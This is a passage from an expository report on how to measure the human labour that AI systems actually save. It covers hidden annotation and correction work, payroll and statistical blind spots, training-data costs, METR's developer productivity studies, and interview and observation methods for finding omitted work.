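Omissions can also make the system look worse than it is. Clerks who typed by hand also made mistakes that somebody had to find. If finding them took 25 hours a month, the old total was 525 hours and the saving is 374.

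The formula leaves out work that people did only once. If installation took 700 hours, the company recovers them in about two months. The labelling is harder to assign because the software firm sells the same model to many customers. If labelling took 6,000 hours, and 50 customers each use the model for three years, each customer's share is 120 hours, or a little over three hours a month. Omitting the annotators therefore barely changes this company's estimated saving, even though their work equals about three years of full-time work for one person.

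### Hours that leave the payroll

Many companies would use their payroll to calculate how many hours of work AI saves. That figure is correct only if their own employees do all the remaining work.

| Who does the remaining work | Total human hours | Hours on the payroll | Saving according to the payroll | Net labour saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's staff | 151 | 151 | 70% | 70% |
| A contractor corrects and checks | 151 | 60 | 88% | 70% |
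| A contractor does everything | 151 | 0 | 100% | 70% |
| Suppliers correct the readings on a web form | 191 | 71 | 86% | 62% |

The last row uses an assumed time of six minutes for each correction by a supplier, because suppliers make corrections less often than the clerk does. The company's payroll is lower than when its own staff did everything, although people are doing more work in total.

Moving the work abroad also lowers its cost. If the clerk and her colleague earn $20 an hour, their 91 hours of correcting and checking cost $1,820 a month. A contractor in a poorer country who charges $4 an hour would charge $364 for the same hours. The company does save $1,456 a month, but the saving comes from lower wages, which it could have paid without AI.

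Company accounts normally record employees' pay as a staff cost and a contractor's bill as a purchased service. A developer that buys labelled examples may count the cost as research and development. Epoch AI, a research organisation, sorts AI companies' expenses into computing for research and development, other computing, staffing, and "other". Payments to data vendors presumably belong in "other", since the annotators are not the developer's staff. A reader who used the staffing figure to judge how much human work a model needed would miss the annotators' work.

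National statistics also follow the boundaries between firms. Statisticians often measure labour productivity as *value added* per hour worked, where a firm's value added is its sales minus what it buys from other firms. Suppose a small firm only processes invoices for others, using an AI system, and earns $20,000 a month. If its own staff correct and check the system's output, they work 151 hours and the firm produces $132 of value added per hour, ignoring the cost of the software. If it instead pays a contractor $1,820 to correct and check, its value added falls to $18,180, but its staff's hours fall to 60. Its measured productivity rises to $303 an hour, although nobody is working any faster.

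If the contractor is in the same country, the national average is still $132, because statisticians count the contractor's hours and income in another industry. If the contractor is abroad and charges $364, the payment is an import and the country's statistics leave out the 91 hours. National productivity would then be $327 an hour. Some statistical offices also publish measures that treat purchased services as an input, which corrects much of the distortion.

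Gross domestic product (GDP) excludes most services that people perform for themselves, so a customer's unpaid work scanning her own groceries adds nothing to measured output or hours worked. The invoice company's suppliers are businesses, so their staff's extra time would appear in the statistics, but nobody would connect it with an invoice reader.

### What would it cost to rewrite the internet?

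AI developers paid nothing for most of the trillions of words in their language models' training data. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates the cost of hiring people to write that much text.

The two researchers studied 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024 and deliberately set a low price for the writing used to train them. They assumed that writers produce 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median of the minimum wages in 167 countries, which comes to $2.14 per thousand words. Their own paper would take about two hours to write at this speed, and they note in a footnote that it took considerably longer. The method also prices the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, although its 15th edition cost $32 million to produce before printing.

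Even at these rates, the text for every model would have cost more than the training, usually 10 to 1,000 times as much. Training costs include hardware and energy and, for a few models, engineers' salaries. The ratio was 300 for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and 6,000 for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Kandpal and Raffel also looked at ten companies that had recently trained large models. For three of them, the text for one model would have cost more than the company's annual revenue.

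The low wage makes this a cautious estimate of what the text would cost to replace, but not of what it is worth, because an hour of careless typing also costs $3.85. Kandpal and Raffel mention that one could instead value data by its market price or by the benefits it is expected to bring. No developer would knowingly pay more for text than it expected to earn from the model, so in some of these cases the developer would have trained a smaller model, or none, rather than pay the estimated amount.

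A developer that had to pay for every word would buy fewer words. Kandpal and Raffel cite research in which a model trained on the same text four times with little loss of quality. If OpenAI had bought a quarter of GPT-4's text and used it four times, the text would have cost about 75 times as much as the training, instead of 300 times.

The objection that a model learns from public text much as a person does doesn't settle whether developers should pay for that text. A software engineer who reads a blog post about a programming language, speeds up her company's product and gets a promotion doesn't owe the blogger a share of her raise. But a model can learn from millions of bloggers and then compete with them.

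Estimates of the labour AI saves should subtract the hours annotators spent drawing boxes around invoice totals, since nobody would have done that work for any other purpose. The bloggers' hours don't belong in the calculation, because the bloggers would have written their posts anyway.

### What developers pay for human data

Developers do pay for work they commission. Recruiters have advertised $400 an hour for attorneys to train models (PYMNTS, *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, 2026). That is about a hundred times the wage in Kandpal and Raffel's estimate, but the lawyers write very little text by comparison.

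Mercor's revenue gives some idea of the total. The company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from foundation model developers, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), which cites The Information's account of a financial document. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, which would be roughly $410 million for the six months.

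Computing costs developers far more than human data does. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the same half-year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Mercor's revenue from all its foundation-model customers was about 6% of what Anthropic alone spent. Total spending on human data is higher, because Handshake and other data companies also sell to developers.

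Anthropic's own spending on human data is harder to find. Its revenue was $16.286 billion and its operating loss $693 million, so its operating costs were about $17 billion. Subtracting computing and infrastructure leaves about $8 billion. That presumably includes salaries, marketing and much else as well as data vendors, so it is only a very loose upper limit on human data spending.

OpenAI once expected to need less training data. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* describes an old internal forecast that the cost would fall from $500 million to $200 million a year, though the forecast may also have included licences for existing text. Mercor's revenue has since grown by 70% in a year, so demand for human data has not fallen across the industry.

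Not all the money spent on human data reaches the people who produced it. Mercor keeps about a third of its revenue for other costs and profit. Industry insiders quoted in 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) say that in China, some records of how a person used an app are priced at 1,000 to 3,000 yuan each (about $150 to $440). Records of a complete work task can fetch around 10,000 yuan. The seller may be the app's owner. One founder asked a friend at DeepSeek for technical advice, and the friend told him to stop making products and sell his data. The price he could get doesn't indicate how much his users would receive, which might well be nothing.

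### So-so technology

Automation can eliminate a lot of paid work without saving much money. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call such automation *so-so technology*. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) observe that automation reduces demand for labour by taking tasks away from workers. It can also lower a firm's production costs, and the firm may then cut its prices, sell more and hire people for other tasks. If costs hardly fall, workers lose the old tasks and gain little in return. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore worry more about mediocre automation than about the "brilliant" kind.

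In Robohub's *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality*, Acemoglu calls technologies such as self-checkout and automated telephone menus "cost-saving devices for firms that just reduce their costs a little bit".

The invoice reader could be one of these, even though it saves 70% of the labour. Typing the invoices by hand cost $10,000 a month at $20 an hour. If the company's IT staff earn $60 an hour for upkeep, the remaining human work costs $5,420 a month. Whether the system is worth buying then depends on the software fee.

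| Monthly software fee | Apparent saving, omitting human work | Actual saving |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $9,000 | $3,580 |
| $4,000 | $6,000 | $580 |
| $6,000 | $4,000 | −$1,420 |

At a fee of $4,000, the company eliminates 349 hours of work a month but saves only $580, which makes the system a so-so technology. A manager who forgot the human work would think the company had cut costs by 60%. If the fee were $6,000, she would buy a system that loses money. Acemoglu described this kind of mistake to MIT Sloan, saying that hype leads companies to overestimate the benefits of new technologies and automate too much.

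The manager will probably notice a loss eventually, because the salaries and the software fee both appear in her accounts. The mistake can last much longer if customers do the work. Suppose a shop serves 300 customers a day, and a cashier takes two minutes to scan each order while the customer waits. The cashier and the customers each spend 10 hours a day at the checkout. At self-checkout, each customer takes four minutes, or 20 hours in total, and an attendant spends four hours helping. The shop's paid hours fall by 60%, but the total time spent by staff and customers rises from 20 hours to 24.

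Customers who avoid a queue might still save time overall. If the machines spare each of them two minutes of queueing, that saves another ten hours, and the total falls. Estimating the real saving would require timing both the queue and the checkout, and a payroll report can't provide those times. Moradi and colleagues cite an industry measure in which 96% of American grocery shops offer self-checkout and it handles 29% of grocery transactions, so a few minutes per customer add up.

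Economists and their critics disagree about how much automation has harmed workers overall. Boston Review's *Technology is unlikely to create shared prosperity*, a reply to Acemoglu, questions whether automation explains why growth since the 1970s has been less widely shared. Whatever caused wages to stagnate across the economy, a particular system can still be a so-so technology, one that displaces workers for little gain.

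### Treating every human hour as a failure

The invoice reader still saves labour once the clerk's queue is counted, so dismissing it as a fraud would be the opposite mistake to ignoring the queue. People spend 151 hours a month on the system, compared with 500 on the same task before. If the checks and upkeep stayed the same, corrections could rise from 1,200 to about 6,400 a month before the system stopped saving labour.

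A system can save time even if a person is involved in every case. If the clerk's colleague looked at all 8,800 other invoices, at half a minute each, the checking would take 73 hours instead of 11. The headline "People review 100% of the AI's work" would then be true, but the company would still save about 287 hours, or 57%.

Human work can also increase while the saving grows. If the company doubled its business to 20,000 invoices a month and the upkeep stayed the same, people would spend 242 hours on the system, 91 more than before. Typing all the invoices by hand would take 1,000 hours, so the saving would be 76%. Counting only the extra staff time would make a successful system appear to be getting worse.

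Waymo is a real example of how large the difference can be. It had about 70 remote workers on duty, but if half of its cars were on the road, the same number of ordinary taxis would have needed about 1,500 drivers. Not all of Waymo's cleaning and repair work is an extra cost, because ordinary taxis need it too, but developing its software is. While the fleet is small, the cost of the engineers who do this could cancel much or all of the saving. Ten times as many cars would probably need many more remote workers, but they wouldn't need ten times as many engineers.

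## How far can a study rely on what participants say about AI?

Few employers time this work, so researchers who want to calculate net labour saved usually have to ask the people who do it or manage them how many hours it takes. Suppose the invoice clerk tells a researcher that corrections take her four hours a day because suppliers keep changing their layouts. Her answer is a *report* of what happens, and the researcher could confirm the four hours with a stopwatch. It is also an *act*, because she is explaining why the queue is never empty and making it clear that this isn't her fault.

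The sociologists Marvin Scott and Stanford Lyman described such acts in *Accounts* (1968), using "account" narrowly to mean what people say when somebody questions their conduct. A speaker who gives an excuse admits that something went wrong but denies full responsibility for it, while one who gives a justification accepts responsibility but denies that the act was wrong. The clerk who blames the suppliers is giving an excuse. She would be giving a justification if she said that she ignores errors of under two dollars because they aren't worth a phone call. Listeners can reject either, so people choose the version that a particular listener is likely to accept.

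For *Opening Pandora's Box* (1984), Nigel Gilbert and Michael Mulkay interviewed biochemists who disagreed about how cells store energy, and compared the interviews with the biochemists' papers. The papers presented conclusions as following from experiments. In the interviews, the biochemists also talked about hunches, rivalry and stubbornness, mostly to explain why their opponents were wrong, while they tended to attribute their own views to the evidence. Gilbert and Mulkay concluded that sociologists should study how scientists construct these accounts instead of trying to combine them into one true history.

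That conclusion seems too strong for most questions about AI. An excuse can be true, and whether the clerk's figure of four hours is about right doesn't depend on why she mentioned it. But knowing why a speaker says something helps a researcher guess the direction of the error. For example, a manager who approved a purchase has a reason to describe it as a success, while an employee who thinks the machine will replace her has a reason to describe its failures.

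### Four robots, two descriptions

At the airport with the floor-cleaning robots, Kang and Fox compared what administrators, managers and the robot company told them with what the cleaners said.

| Subject | Administrators, managers and the robot company | Cleaners |
|---|---|---|
| What the robots do | They fit into employees' routines and take work away from them | They jerk back and forth in crowds, stop and spill water every day |
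| Training | Shift managers coach the staff, who gain skills that help their careers | Cleaners have to radio a supervisor, and at least one asked for proper training |
| Safety | The robots signal to passengers that it is safe to travel | Passengers jump in front of the robots or try to ride them, and there have been near misses |
| Jobs | Staff were anxious at first, but managers answered their questions | Most of those in the workshops were worried about their jobs |

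A study of administrators alone would have concluded that the robots supplemented the night shift's cleaning and that careful communication had calmed nervous staff. It would probably have recommended more help for people not yet used to the machines. Kang and Fox could easily have ended up with that study if they hadn't added the workshops with cleaners.

How closely people worked with the robots seems to have mattered more than whether they were managers. Antoni, a senior shift manager, had received more training on the robots than anyone else. But when he went through the administrators' maintenance checklist with the researchers, he circled five of its fourteen tasks because nobody had taught him how to do them. When a robot broke down, he left an unused scrubber on top of it. If it had moved by his next shift, he knew the technician had come. He and another shift manager also pointed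 out four places where a robot had hit or damaged something, or nearly done so. Interviews with these two would have revealed the breakdowns and the poor training, but might not have revealed the cleaners' fears about their jobs, which the lead manager thought he had dealt with.

The cleaners' version has weaknesses too. People who expect a machine to replace them may dwell on its faults. The researchers also opened the workshops with comic strips showing staff responding to spills and removing a robot's scrubbers, so spills were bound to come up. The cleaners recalled near misses but gave no figure for how often they happened. One question in the workshops was whether the ultraviolet light worked at all, and neither a cleaner nor an administrator could tell without taking samples from the floor.

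Some claims are much more credible because people with opposite interests support them. For example, the cleaners suspected that the daytime robots were there for show. The airport's own marketing team said one aim of such technology was to reassure passengers, and two shift managers said administrators had insisted on having the robots out during the day.

### Developers who thought they were faster

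People also misjudge work they do themselves, so distance from the work can't be the whole problem. The best-known evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who contribute to large public software projects and had worked on their projects for five years on average.

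The developers listed real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each job. They completed 246 jobs, which took two hours on average. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude models that are now long out of date.

Participants forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. The jobs on which they could use AI took 19% longer. A job that takes 100 minutes without AI would therefore have taken 119 minutes with it, but participants would have believed it took 80. Economists and machine-learning experts who read a description of the experiment made even less accurate predictions, with both groups expecting AI to cut the time by nearly 40%.

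The 19% also comes from self-report, because the developers recorded how long each job took. Becker and colleagues checked these records against recordings of the developers' screens. For the same jobs, the slowdown was 24% by the developers' figures and 25% by the length of the recordings. The developers also predicted fairly well which jobs would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6. So they gave accurate figures for single jobs but badly misjudged the effect of AI.

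A developer can answer "How long did this take?" from recent experience, but to say how much time AI saved, she has to estimate how long the same job would have taken without it. She may base that estimate on how hard the work felt. Some developers said that AI made the work less effortful, and 69% kept using Cursor after the experiment. But others noticed no difference in effort, and Becker and colleagues regard this explanation as unproven.

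Sixteen people is a small sample, and the true slowdown could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reanalysed the public data and got 19% or 24% depending on how he averaged the jobs, or 34% if he ignored that the AI jobs happened to be slightly harder. But even if the slowdown was only 2%, the developers' belief that they had saved 20% was 22 percentage points too favourable.

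However, the trial can't show that any developer was wrong about a particular job. Developers did each job only once, either with AI or without it, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. Lijo calculates that AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the jobs. A developer who says AI saved her an hour on one job may be right, even if she is wrong about how it affected her work over the month.

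### Later comparisons

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that jobs with AI took the returning developers 18% less time and the new ones 4% less, though both estimates are also consistent with no change. METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut their pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had kept some jobs out of the experiment. One avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

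The developers' beliefs about AI had therefore started to determine what METR could measure. If those beliefs were right, the jobs that would have shown this were missing from the data. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) estimated from the same data that AI saved 6% of developers' time overall, but 12% on jobs that they had expected it to shorten substantially. If that estimate is right, the developers had some idea of where AI would help.

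The pilot in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoided the problem by giving everyone AI and the same task, which was to speed up a program for training models. Participants with the newer of two Claude models needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight. Present tools are much better than those of early 2025. But this design compares one model with another, so it can't test people's beliefs about working without AI.

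METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the change in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They knew about the earlier trial, which may have made them more accurate or just more cautious.

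Seven respondents to METR's survey claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could check the published work of two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. Respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the months when developers in METR's trial were working more slowly with it. The two results don't contradict each other, because the trial involved different people and slower work can be more valuable, but the survey alone would not have revealed a slowdown.

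Reported time savings can also fall while the technology improves. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes a survey by the software company Atlassian in which the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, although the models had improved greatly. Perhaps developers had begun to compare their work with the previous month's, when they already had AI, rather than with their work before AI. The answers also differed by role, as engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers did on managing and correcting AI output.

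Participants' satisfaction with an AI tool is a poor substitute for an estimate of the time it saves. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) reports answers from 2,898 engineers about GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Although 86% were satisfied with it, around 60% said that it had saved them less than an hour. Many of them evidently liked it for other reasons, so a researcher who asked only whether the tool was good would have drawn the wrong conclusion about time.

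A mechanical record may measure something different from what participants were asked about, so it isn't automatically better than their answers. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82.3% of the developers surveyed said AI had increased their productivity, and logs from their code editors showed that AI users were typing more and more characters. Typing more is weak support for the claim, since a productive developer might type less and let the AI do it. In a note on estimating time savings from logs of AI sessions, METR (2026) divides the estimated time without AI by the estimated time with it. Even a complete log of work done with AI can't show how long the work would have taken without it.

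People other than programmers also overestimate how much time AI saves them. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 2,691 people, using short tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or naming five Olympic medallists. People predicted that AI would save them 55.7 seconds on average, but it saved 7.5. They were nearly right about how long the tasks would take without AI (99 seconds predicted, 93.7 measured), but they expected the tasks to take half as long with AI as they actually did. Much of the time they hadn't expected went into writing the prompt.

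Participants also used AI on more tasks than a separate group had predicted, 47% instead of 33%. Because the two groups were different people, Yu and colleagues can't say how wrong any individual was. The predictions came from people who hadn't yet done the tasks, but experience seems to make such errors worse rather than correct them. Participants who had just used AI on two tasks were more likely to choose it for the next ones, and less inclined to agree that those would be quicker without it.

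### Is talk cheap?

Anthropologists were debating how far to rely on what participants say long before AI. In *The Problem of Informant Accuracy* (1984), Russell Bernard and colleagues reviewed studies that compared what people said they had done with a record of it. In some of their own studies, they had asked people, including amateur radio operators, who they talked to most, and then checked the answers against monitored conversations. They concluded that about half of what informants report is probably wrong in some way.

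That figure is a poor guide to how much to discount any one account, because it covers many kinds of question and includes trivial errors. The pattern of the errors is more useful. Linton Freeman, Kimball Romney and Sue Freeman (1987) asked people who had attended a seminar who else had been there. The attendees tended to name regulars who had stayed away that day and forget visitors who had come, so their memory of the session had drifted towards a typical one. A clerk who says she fixes about 60 invoices a day may similarly be describing a normal day. Her answer is good evidence about her routine but could miss the week when the scanner failed.

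In *Talk Is Cheap* (2014), the sociologists Colin Jerolmack and Shamus Khan made the broader criticism that researchers commit an *attitudinal fallacy* when they infer what people do in a situation from what they say about it elsewhere. Their main point is that what someone does depends on who else is there and what is happening, and an interview removes both. The inference can therefore be wrong even when people neither lie nor forget. For example, a developer can sincerely say that she reads every line an AI writes, then approve a hundred lines unread because a colleague is waiting.

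The classic example of people saying one thing and doing another is from the 1930s, when the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple. Only one of the 251 hotels and restaurants they visited turned them away. When he wrote to them afterwards, more than 90% of those that replied said they wouldn't accept Chinese guests. The comparison is imperfect because the person who answered the letter may not have been the person at the desk, and LaPiere, who was white, was often with the couple. But those differences are close to what Jerolmack and Khan mean by a situation.

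Michèle Lamont and Ann Swidler replied in *Methodological Pluralism and the Possibilities and Limits of Interviewing* (2014) that the right method depends on the question. Interviews can show how people classify others, what they hope for and what they are ashamed of, which an observer cannot see directly. A researcher can also interview people in twenty workplaces in the time it takes to get to know one. Stephen Vaisey, another sociologist, objected that the attitudes people report often do predict their behaviour, so calling the inference from one to the other a fallacy goes too far.

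Both replies are persuasive for studies of AI. An observer beside an office worker can see that she rewrites a chatbot's draft, but not whether she distrusts it or just dislikes its tone. Someone who labelled invoices three years ago can describe that work in an interview, though no one can observe it any more. But Lamont and Swidler defend interviews as a way to learn how people see their world, which doesn't help a researcher who wants to know how long the rewriting took. Researchers also have to observe people to discover what they leave out when they describe their day, as in the laboratories Forsythe studied.

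### What an interview is good evidence for

How much to trust a participant's answer depends on whether she could have observed what she describes and how much of it she has to reconstruct. The invoice company example includes both observed and reconstructed claims.

| Claim | Example | Strength of the answer as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning, category or status | The head of accounts doesn't regard corrections as data entry | Strong |
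| Something has happened at least once | The clerk has seen the model misread a decimal comma | Fairly strong if she was there |
| Frequency or duration | She corrects 1,200 invoices a month, at four minutes each | Weaker, unless she kept a record |
| The difference that AI made | The system saves 349 hours a month | Weaker still |
| Work out of the speaker's sight | The software firm's labelling took very little time | Weakest |

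Participants' answers are strongest as evidence of meanings and categories, because how people talk is part of what the researcher is studying. If the head of accounts calls the clerk's morning work "keeping an eye on the system", her phrase is direct evidence of how she classifies it. She might choose a more flattering phrase for a visitor, but that would still show what she thinks a visitor will respect.

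Researchers can also find out fairly easily whether something ever happens by asking, particularly if the speaker gains nothing by admitting it. Antoni's five circled tasks, for example, made him look unprepared. Frequency is harder to establish because people remember what is normal, and duration is harder because few people watch the clock. The developers in METR's trial reported durations well only because they recorded each job as they finished it. The effect of AI is even harder to establish, for the same reason that the developers' later estimates were wrong.

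People can only guess about work they never see, or repeat what they have heard about it. This matters more as AI moves work from one person to another. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million records of work at 718 firms. After firms adopted AI agents, developers produced more code, but colleagues took longer to review it, made more comments and sent more of it back. A developer could truthfully tell an interviewer that an agent had saved her an afternoon without knowing that a colleague had spent an extra hour reviewing the code.

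Lijo illustrates the problem with two analysts who use AI to write the same one-page brief, which takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft, doesn't check it and finishes in six. If an interviewer asked how much time they had saved, the second analyst would report the larger saving. She would be right about her own time, but her answer would leave out the time someone else might spend dealing with the two wrong figures.

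It is tempting to deal with doubtful answers by collecting more of them. This works if people err in different directions, because their mistakes then cancel out. It doesn't work if they share a blind spot. Suppose that the airport's cleaners really spent 60 minutes a day on the robots. Managers notice only the worst breakdowns, so their estimates average 15 minutes, with a standard deviation of 10. If *b* is the error the managers share, *s* the standard deviation and *n* the number of interviews, the typical error of their average is

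√(*b*² + *s*²/*n*).

Here *b* is 45 minutes. With four managers the typical error is 45.3 minutes, and with a hundred it is 45.0. The extra 96 interviews reduce the error by only about 0.3 minutes, but they make the managers' average look very precise. Researchers who do long interviews often stop when further interviews add nothing new, a point they call *saturation*. If everyone they interview has the same job, they may reach that point quickly because the interviewees have all missed the same things.

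Better questions only partly help. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 AI practitioners about how they involve users and other affected people. Most questions were about one specific system the respondent had worked on, so that people would describe experience instead of good intentions. This should make answers about what developers did more accurate, but a developer who says she consulted users can't report whether the users thought anyone had listened.

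### Fourteen interviews about anti-trafficking software

For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design, evaluate or govern AI systems meant to combat human trafficking, to find out why people who all want to stop trafficking disagree about what is ethical. Some of these systems search online data for signs of exploitation, and others advise people who may be victims.

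Interviews are well suited to finding out why people treat data as they do. One participant, N, works for an organisation whose chatbot helps people who may be exploited, and considers stored data dangerous because an abuser might be watching. E, who works with dark-web intelligence, treats similar data as leads and said that protecting data at all costs is "kind of a hindrance to the cause". An observer could have watched both for a week without learning why they treat data so differently. Even if E was trying to sound tough for an academic, the answer shows what E considers a good reason for treating data this way.

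Some answers are easier to understand as things participants do, such as shifting responsibility, than as reports of fact. L, a technology developer, said that whoever applies a tool is responsible for its ethics, not whoever builds it. Do-Ngoc and Carmel describe this as displacing responsibility, and Scott and Lyman would have called it an excuse. L's answer is evidence of how L understands a developer's job, but not of whether L's own tools do any harm.

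N said that the chatbot has no user accounts, has a button for leaving quickly, and resets a session after two hours of inactivity. This is a good report because N was in a position to know these things and anybody with access to the chatbot could check them. N also mentioned contracts that limit how long other companies can keep the data. N can know what the contracts require, but would need an audit to know what those companies actually do.

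Claims about how common something is are much weaker. H, who works on business software, said of trafficking in supply chains that "most of the companies don't care about it". H has presumably met many such companies, but this is an impression of customers and can't support a percentage. F's description of organisations emailing spreadsheets of survivors' data without proper safeguards is decent evidence that this happens, but not a good guide to how often.

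The hardest answer to interpret came from A, who works on investigations that link visa, travel and financial records. When the interviewer asked whether demographic indicators could contribute to racial profiling, A replied, "I don't know how much more to add to that, sorry". Do-Ngoc and Carmel suggest that an investigator's outlook may make worries about racial profiling difficult to put into words. But A may also have been wary of saying something quotable about race, or may never have thought about the question. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to watch A decide which cases to pursue when nationality was one of the clues.

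Do-Ngoc and Carmel acknowledge that they rely on accounts instead of observing how the systems are built or used, that they can't assess the systems' effects, and that they interviewed no survivors or workers. They found six participants through professional connections and five through other participants, which means many of them probably belong to the same circles. Interviewing another fourteen developers and investigators would give a fuller picture of how such people reason, but they might still not know how the annotators told an advertisement for trafficking from one for consensual sex work, and they couldn't say what happened to a woman whose advertisement the software flagged by mistake.

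## How can a study find the work that accounts omit?

To find omitted work, a researcher has to look beyond what one group can see and counts as work. Every method misses some work, so the best choice depends on where the omitted workers are likely to be.

### Watching and recording

*Shadowing* means following someone through the working day and noting what they do. It is good at finding work that people don't think to mention, such as the Indian annotators' habit of tilting a screen towards a neighbour. At the wholesale company, an observer might see the invoice clerk leave her queue to calm an angry supplier on the phone. But the clerk may work more carefully with a stranger watching, and the observer can only be in one place at a time.

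Shadowing also tends to miss rare events. Suppose the scanner jams badly on one shift in twenty. Someone who watches two shifts has about a 10% chance of seeing a bad jam, and would need to watch 45 shifts to have a 90% chance.

Studying a breakdown soon after it happens can be a quicker way to find omitted work. The researcher asks who noticed first, whom they phoned, and which payments had to wait. Colleagues often discover then how much they relied on somebody's repairs, which they hadn't noticed before. Researchers should never cause a breakdown in a hospital to study it, but a software outage or an employee's holiday can serve the same purpose. Studying only breakdowns would make a system look worse than it is on an ordinary day.

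System logs cover every shift. They can show that the clerk changed 1,200 totals in a month, regardless of how many she remembers, but they don't record the phone call in which she learned the right total. Nor does a record of an open page prove that anyone was reading it. Contractors' bills can reveal workers whom nobody in the office has met, for example through a monthly charge for "exception handling". But bills give prices rather than hours, and they leave out the errors that customers correct for free.

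A diary can capture the phone calls if the clerk writes them down promptly, as METR's developers did with their job times. But people skip entries on their busiest days, which are probably the days with the most repairs. They also leave out whatever they don't regard as work, unless the diary form includes questions about things like helping a colleague.

### Following one result backwards

These methods will miss the labelling contractor's staff unless the staff appear in a bill. To find them, a researcher can trace a single output back through everyone whose work contributed to it. She might start with a total of $412.50 that the company paid last Tuesday. She asks the clerk whether he changed the figure, the administrator when the software firm last retrained the model, the firm where it got its samples, and the contractor which workers drew the boxes. At each step she also asks who would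 have had to act if the figure had been wrong.

The clerk does not handle totals that the model reads correctly, so it is worth tracing at least one easy case and one corrected case. The researcher may reach a company that refuses to name its suppliers. If the product uses a general-purpose model, it will have more contributors than anyone could interview. In either case, the researcher should report where the tracing stopped.

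Better records would make this work easier to trace. Standard checklists for documenting data describe the finished dataset. In *Documenting Data Production Processes*, Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2022) propose also documenting how people produced it. Researchers who had only the labels would find it hard to work out, years later, who changed the labelling instructions and why.

### Asking about the last case

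Interviewers can also avoid some of the problems with self-report by asking about a specific case. A clerk who is asked how she usually handles an invoice tends to describe the routine, so the interviewer can instead ask her to show the last one she handled. She can then identify the supplier and date, and open the page on her screen while she explains what she did.

The last cases that many people handled are a rough sample of the work, though any one of them may be unusual. Suppose clerks at 30 companies each describe the last invoice they handled, and six of those invoices needed a correction. The estimated correction rate is 20%, although the true rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 39%. The sample is only useful if the researcher chooses when to ask, because clerks who choose the time will probably pick a quiet afternoon, when less is going wrong.

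In the *interview to the double*, the participant imagines that a stand-in who looks exactly like her will do her job tomorrow, and tells this double what to do so that nobody notices the switch. Ivar Oddone, an Italian doctor and psychologist, developed the method with Fiat car workers in the 1970s. The invoice clerk might tell her double to start with the Danish supplier, because the model always gets its commas wrong, and not to ask purchasing for anything before ten o'clock. She probably wouldn't mention either point if asked to describe her duties.

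Scaratti (2010), in *Knowing and learning in clinical contexts*, used the technique in a health district in northern Italy to help staff examine and rethink their practices. The technique's main weakness is that people may tell the double how the job ought to be done and leave out their shortcuts. They also can't give instructions for things they do without noticing.

It therefore helps to compare the instructions with the work. Théron's *Enhancing In Situ Observation with the SCI Design* combines shadowing, conversations and the interview to the double, and criticises studies that merely stack methods to compensate for their weaknesses. A researcher could connect the methods by taking the clerk's instructions along while shadowing her, then asking about everything she did that wasn't in them.

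### A union maps its own industry

Outsiders can struggle to find the companies that employ data workers. Some African outsourcing firms describe themselves only as call centres, and a data labeller's contract may call her a "customer service representative". To deal with this in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026) made workers partners in the research. Three researchers from a Swiss data-rights organisation met weekly for seven months with five leaders of the African Content Moderators Union, who knew which firms did this work and under what names.

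Together they mapped 17 firms with operations in 43 of Africa's 55 countries, serving mainly North American and European clients. Only ten of the 17 currently operate on the continent, and some of the others hire Africans to work remotely. The map is much better evidence of where the firms are than of how many people they employ. It lists a staff of 3,047,956 for one company, Africashore, which is almost certainly an error because it would be more than Walmart's.

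The group also wrote a questionnaire. Union members suggested topics from their own experience, adjusted the pay brackets to local wages, and circulated the link. Of the 62 people who reported their actual hours, 38 worked more than eight hours a day. Only 27 of the 61 who answered a question about their contracts had agreed to such long days. Of the 58 who reported their pay, 42 earned $500 a month or less, compared with an average of $590 in Kenya.

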